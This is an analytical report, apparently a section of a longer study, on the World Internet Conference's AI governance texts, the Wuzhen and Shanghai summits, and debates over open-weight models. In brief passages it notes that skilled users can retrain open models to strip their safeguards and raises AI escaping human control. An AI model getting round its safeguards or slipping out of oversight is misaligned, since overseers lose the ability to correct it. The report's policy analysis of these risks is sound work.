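The WIC's first texts on AI set out general principles. It published a research report and consensus on responsible generative AI in 2023 and *Governing AI for Good and for All* in 2024. In their 2025 report, Zeng and colleagues summarize both as calling for generative AI to develop actively but steadily, and for fairer development and governance to narrow the gap between countries. Their own report is far more ambitious and proposes new international institutions, including a mechanism to halt dangerous AI research.

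### The 2025 plan for a UN-centered system

Zeng and colleagues argue that the risks of AI cross borders while AI rules increasingly differ between countries and blocs. As evidence of growing risk, they cite the OECD's AI incident monitor, which recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor draws on news reports, so some of the increase probably reflects more coverage of AI.

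They name four challenges for a global system:

- AI develops quickly and unpredictably, and no international mechanism can respond at the same speed.
- Countries want different things. Those with advanced AI industries worry about security and staying ahead, while developing countries want access, skills and useful applications.
- Governments, companies, researchers and the public all have a part in governance, but it is unclear who is responsible for what.
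- Geopolitical rivalry makes countries less able to deal with the risks together.

The second challenge has the strongest numerical evidence. Zeng and colleagues use a UN count in which only seven of the 193 member states had joined all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 had joined none. They cite Stanford's AI Index for private AI investment in 2024, but give $10.91 billion for the United States and $930 million for China, while the index has $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion. Both figures are a tenth of the correct amount, so the ratio between the two countries is still right, but the error is surprising in a report that dozens of experts discussed.

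The safety chapter covers loss of control over autonomous weapons, the collapse of power or financial systems, and threats to human survival. Most of the remedies are ways of sharing information, such as joint tests of frontier models, a common scale for grading risks, and cross-border reporting of misuse. The most drastic is an emergency mechanism that would let countries jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or halt a deployment. Zeng and colleagues cite the emergency committee under the World Health Organization's health regulations as a precedent. But that committee only advises, and countries can ignore the WHO's emergency recommendations, as many did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Stopping an AI project against its owner's will would take much stronger powers, and the report does not specify who would make or enforce that decision.

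Other precedents come from nuclear inspections, climate science, trade, aviation and shipping. Zeng and colleagues concede that AI governance can't simply copy any of these, because AI changes faster and spreads into more areas. They are less frank about how the older systems have failed. For example, they praise the World Trade Organization for settling disputes efficiently and with binding force, but its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A global AI body would face the same danger if a major power lost interest.

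Zeng and colleagues want a UN platform at the center of the system, with a mandate from the General Assembly and built on the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies. It would coordinate the UN agencies that already work on AI, set standards and have some oversight powers. International conventions could gradually add obligations for member states. The argument for the UN is that nearly every country belongs to it, so its rules would have a legitimacy that a small group's rules lack.

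Zeng and colleagues complain that international negotiations take years while AI changes by the month or even the week, but a platform answerable to nearly 200 governments would hardly be quicker. They suggest sorting the talks by risk, with experts handling routine matters and heads of government stepping in only for the gravest. This might save time on small questions, but it would do little to speed up talks on the large ones on which governments disagree.

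The appendix lists 25 proposed mechanisms, most of which have a precedent in another field. None has a deadline, a budget or a named lead country, so the experts who had asked for more workable proposals in September 2025 got only part of what they wanted.

Much of the report fits Chinese policy. Zeng and colleagues criticize export controls and "small cliques" of countries, call for respect for national sovereignty, and offer China's rules on labeling AI-generated content as a reference for others. But they also cover American and European work, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many Western researchers share their concern about losing control of AI. The AI committee's standards program also has a 2025 report, but neither its text nor a summary was found.

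### The 2026 report on frontier AI

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is narrower and focuses on the most capable models. No public copy of the full text has turned up, so only its outline is known. Zeng told People's Daily that the report maps the risks, reviews current practice, identifies the main gaps and weak points in governance, and proposes ways for countries and organizations to coordinate better.

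The meetings during the drafting give some idea of the details. In March, Zeng planned to examine where the world agrees and disagrees about AI risks, and whether existing governance frameworks can adapt and work together (World Internet Conference, 2026). According to 金融界's machine-written summary, participants in the July seminar named misuse of models, cyberattacks, false information and the spread of risks across borders, and thought that no country, institution or technical approach could cope alone. They also wanted better ways to identify, assess, monitor, warn of, intervene in and prevent risks, a list that covers nearly all of a regulator's work and gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

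Observers disagree about how much countries already agree. Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the World Internet Conference (2026) that legislation in the EU, the United States and China is very similar on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. If he is right, the fragmentation that worried Zeng and colleagues in 2025 has more to do with politics than with the content of the rules, and governments might be able to cooperate on technical matters even while they quarrel.

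China's domestic guidance is easier to examine. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's guidance and published it in September 2026. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI's growing links to the physical world spread online risks there. The committee also sees signs that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether AI could develop beyond what people can foresee and control. The WIC's frontier report probably discusses similar risks, since the head of the CAC chairs the WIC, but this is a guess.

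### The Action Initiative and the problem of open models

The other main AI text of November 2026 was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. According to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026), its 18 proposals fall under four headings: open development, security and trust, participation in governance, and sharing the benefits widely. Zhejiang Online reports that the WIC addressed the initiative to governments, international organizations, technology companies, technical communities and the public. The full text of the proposals has not been found.

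The theme came from Xi. Xinhua reported that openness was the first of four points he made about global AI governance in Shanghai in July. China also has a commercial interest in openness, because its companies make many of the leading open models. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run and change it. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, and one of these models has over 170,000 derivatives.

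Open AI models have real benefits. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) describes how Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build a system that gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled those languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the summit that AI can only become widespread if it is open source.

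But what helps Mwebaze also helps criminals. Wang Jian was addressing this problem when he called for balancing sharing with preventing risks, but the press reports don't mention a solution from him.

The most useful discussion took place between two engineers at the main forum, as recorded in 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026), a Guangming Online report. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen language model project, listed three extra dangers of open models:

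- A developer can't recall an open model. If a fault appears in a closed one, the company can fix it at any time.
- Open models have no outside layer of protection, such as a company's filters, and other developers may get around the safeguards inside the model.
- Open release spreads AI faster, so governance has to make sure that release is responsible.

Liu was agreeing with Gao Xi of DeepSeek, who had spoken before him. Gao had said that malicious people or AI can also abuse closed models, but that open release could make the problem bigger. DeepSeek's engineers are analyzing their models and limiting some abilities of the open versions. This is a sensible precaution, but users with enough skill can retrain a model to remove its limits, which is the second danger Liu described.

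Liu thought that restricting openness couldn't solve the problem by itself, and wanted laws and technical standards as well. Laws can deter misuse, and punish it where the police can find the culprit, but they can't bring back a model that people have already copied thousands of times. The most dangerous abilities therefore have to be caught before release, and a serious rule would have to specify which tests a model must pass and which results would keep its weights private.

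Nii Quaynor, the Ghanaian internet pioneer, came closest to a principle for such a rule, saying that openness doesn't require publishing everything and that limits should be justified, proportionate and transparent. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues had also listed open-source algorithms among the sensitive resources that need international rules. Neither the four headings nor the press coverage of the Action Initiative mentions a threshold for release. Unless one of the 18 proposals sets one, the initiative includes both openness and safety without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

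### Summits, forums and training

The WIC presents its texts at the Wuzhen Summit, where many other events also draw attendees' attention. The 2026 summit had a record 27 sub-forums, and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held a separate meeting on people-centered AI.

Premier Li Qiang gave the main speech on 3 November. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), he said that technology should increase people's abilities and choices, not make people subordinate to it or widen the gaps between them. He promised developing countries technology transfer and help with digital infrastructure. He said China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns but opposed a "digital iron curtain", presumably meaning American restrictions on Chinese technology. The reports of the speech contain no new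 rule or commitment on AI safety.

*China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, repeated much of this almost word for word the same day. The summit thus gives the government an international audience for its existing policy. Foreign guests also bring their own messages. Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, asked for human rights and vulnerable users to be protected, and Yolanda Díaz, a deputy prime minister of Spain, wanted AI that is open and available to everyone.

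The WIC also holds a smaller Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong. Guests at the summit's AI Security and Governance Forum on 14 April 2026 included Gurry, CAC chief engineer Wu Dong, and Daniel Cheung, Hong Kong's acting commissioner for digital policy. China Daily (2026) lists the state body CNCERT and Zhongguancun Laboratory among the forum's organizers, and its supporters were Chinese companies. Participants discussed technical risks and international cooperation, but China Daily doesn't mention any agreement. On the same day, eight think tanks presented reports on subjects such as open-source AI, testing, and safety, according to BCCCI's *WIC Think Tank Cooperation Program releases research outcomes at 2026 Asia-Pacific Summit* (2026).

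The Digital Academy works with fewer people than the forums do, but for longer, and may eventually have more influence. The World Internet Conference reported that more than 40 senior officials from Asia, Africa and Latin America attended the academy's November 2025 course. They worked in fields including trade, finance, science, tourism and natural resources. Ren told them to make security and inclusiveness part of all digital governance. Some of these officials may later help write their countries' rules or choose their AI suppliers, and the course could make them more familiar with Chinese rules and companies. There is no public evidence yet that any of them has changed a policy as a result.

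### Evidence of influence

None of the WIC's AI texts is binding. Zeng and colleagues offer their report as a reference, the Action Initiative is an appeal, and the WIC has no member states to bind. 刘 and colleagues list the initiative and the frontier report among the 2026 summit's releases, not among the items it approved. The coverage doesn't mention signatures from ministers or anyone else. In 2014 the organizers sought their guests' support for a declaration, then dropped it after some guests objected. Now that the WIC is an organization, it can avoid that embarrassment by publishing texts in its own name, but unsigned texts don't prove that other countries agree.

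No UN body, foreign government, standards organization or company outside China is known to have cited a WIC report as a reason for a decision on AI. This means little for the 2026 texts, which are only a month old, but more for the 2025 report, which has been out for a year.

The UN has done some of what Zeng and colleagues recommended, but the WIC was supporting a process already under way. In July 2026, the UN brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first report of a new international scientific panel available to them, as described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The General Assembly had decided to create both the dialogue and the panel before the WIC's report came out, and Zeng and colleagues cite that decision.

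The UN's technology envoy sent a message to the July seminar, and staff of several UN agencies have commented on drafts. The WIC can therefore get the UN's attention, though UN officials speak at many events.

The WIC's influence on technical standards also seems small so far. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said in Wuzhen that he hoped the summit would do more to coordinate standards, according to Science and Technology Daily. Hu Naying of the research institute CAICT, a contributor to the 2025 report, thought the ITU should produce technical standards while Wuzhen builds agreement among different groups, which is a modest but realistic role for the WIC. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an ITU group on trust and identity for AI agents, came to Wuzhen for the first time in 2026 to learn about Chinese companies in her field.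 Contacts like hers may influence a standard years later, even if the standard doesn't mention the WIC.

The summit's effect on business is much easier to see. Zhejiang Online reported 116 projects worth 116.3 billion yuan at the summit's digital industry meeting in 2026. The host town's annual output grew from less than 3 billion yuan before the first summit to 11.5 billion in 2025, though not all of that growth is due to the summit.

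### The Shanghai conference and the new cooperation organization

Foreign specialists write much more about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, than about the WIC. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) calls WAIC "China's flagship AI event". In 2026, DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collected specialists' views on Xi's speech there, and the Asia Society published visitors' observations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). I found no comparable outside assessment of the WIC's AI reports.

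The choice of speakers suggests that China's leaders also rank Shanghai above Wuzhen for AI. In 2025, Li Qiang opened the WAIC in Shanghai, and the propaganda chief Li Shulei spoke in Wuzhen. In 2026, Xi went to Shanghai and Li Qiang to Wuzhen. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended the Shanghai meeting, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

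The Chinese government uses the WAIC to announce its own plans. The 2025 conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full on its website the same day. A year later, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, released a plan with other departments for AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Such plans don't bind other countries either, but the departments that issue them can carry them out with their own staff and money, while the WIC has to persuade others to act.

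The WIC and the WAIC overlap on safety. On 19 July 2026 the WAIC held its own forum on frontier AI and agents, where more than 20 experts discussed monitoring risks and dealing with agents that get out of control. According to a state television report on 科学网, its five publications included technical tools, rules for grading risks and emergency plans, which sound closer to practical use than the WIC's proposals for institutions. The WIC instead has a permanent membership and a committee that works throughout the year. It also deals with the internet as a whole, while the WAIC is about AI.

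The World AI Cooperation Organization is a third project. China proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Its status in late 2026 is unclear. Nahima Díaz, the head of Nicaragua's telecommunications regulator, spoke of it in Wuzhen that November as if it already provided a platform for training and exchanging knowledge, but no founding agreement or list of members has turned up. Zeng and colleagues mention the proposal in their 2025 report but don't explain how the new organization would fit with the UN platform they want. If governments join it as members, they could use it to negotiate commitments to each other, which they can't do through the WIC.
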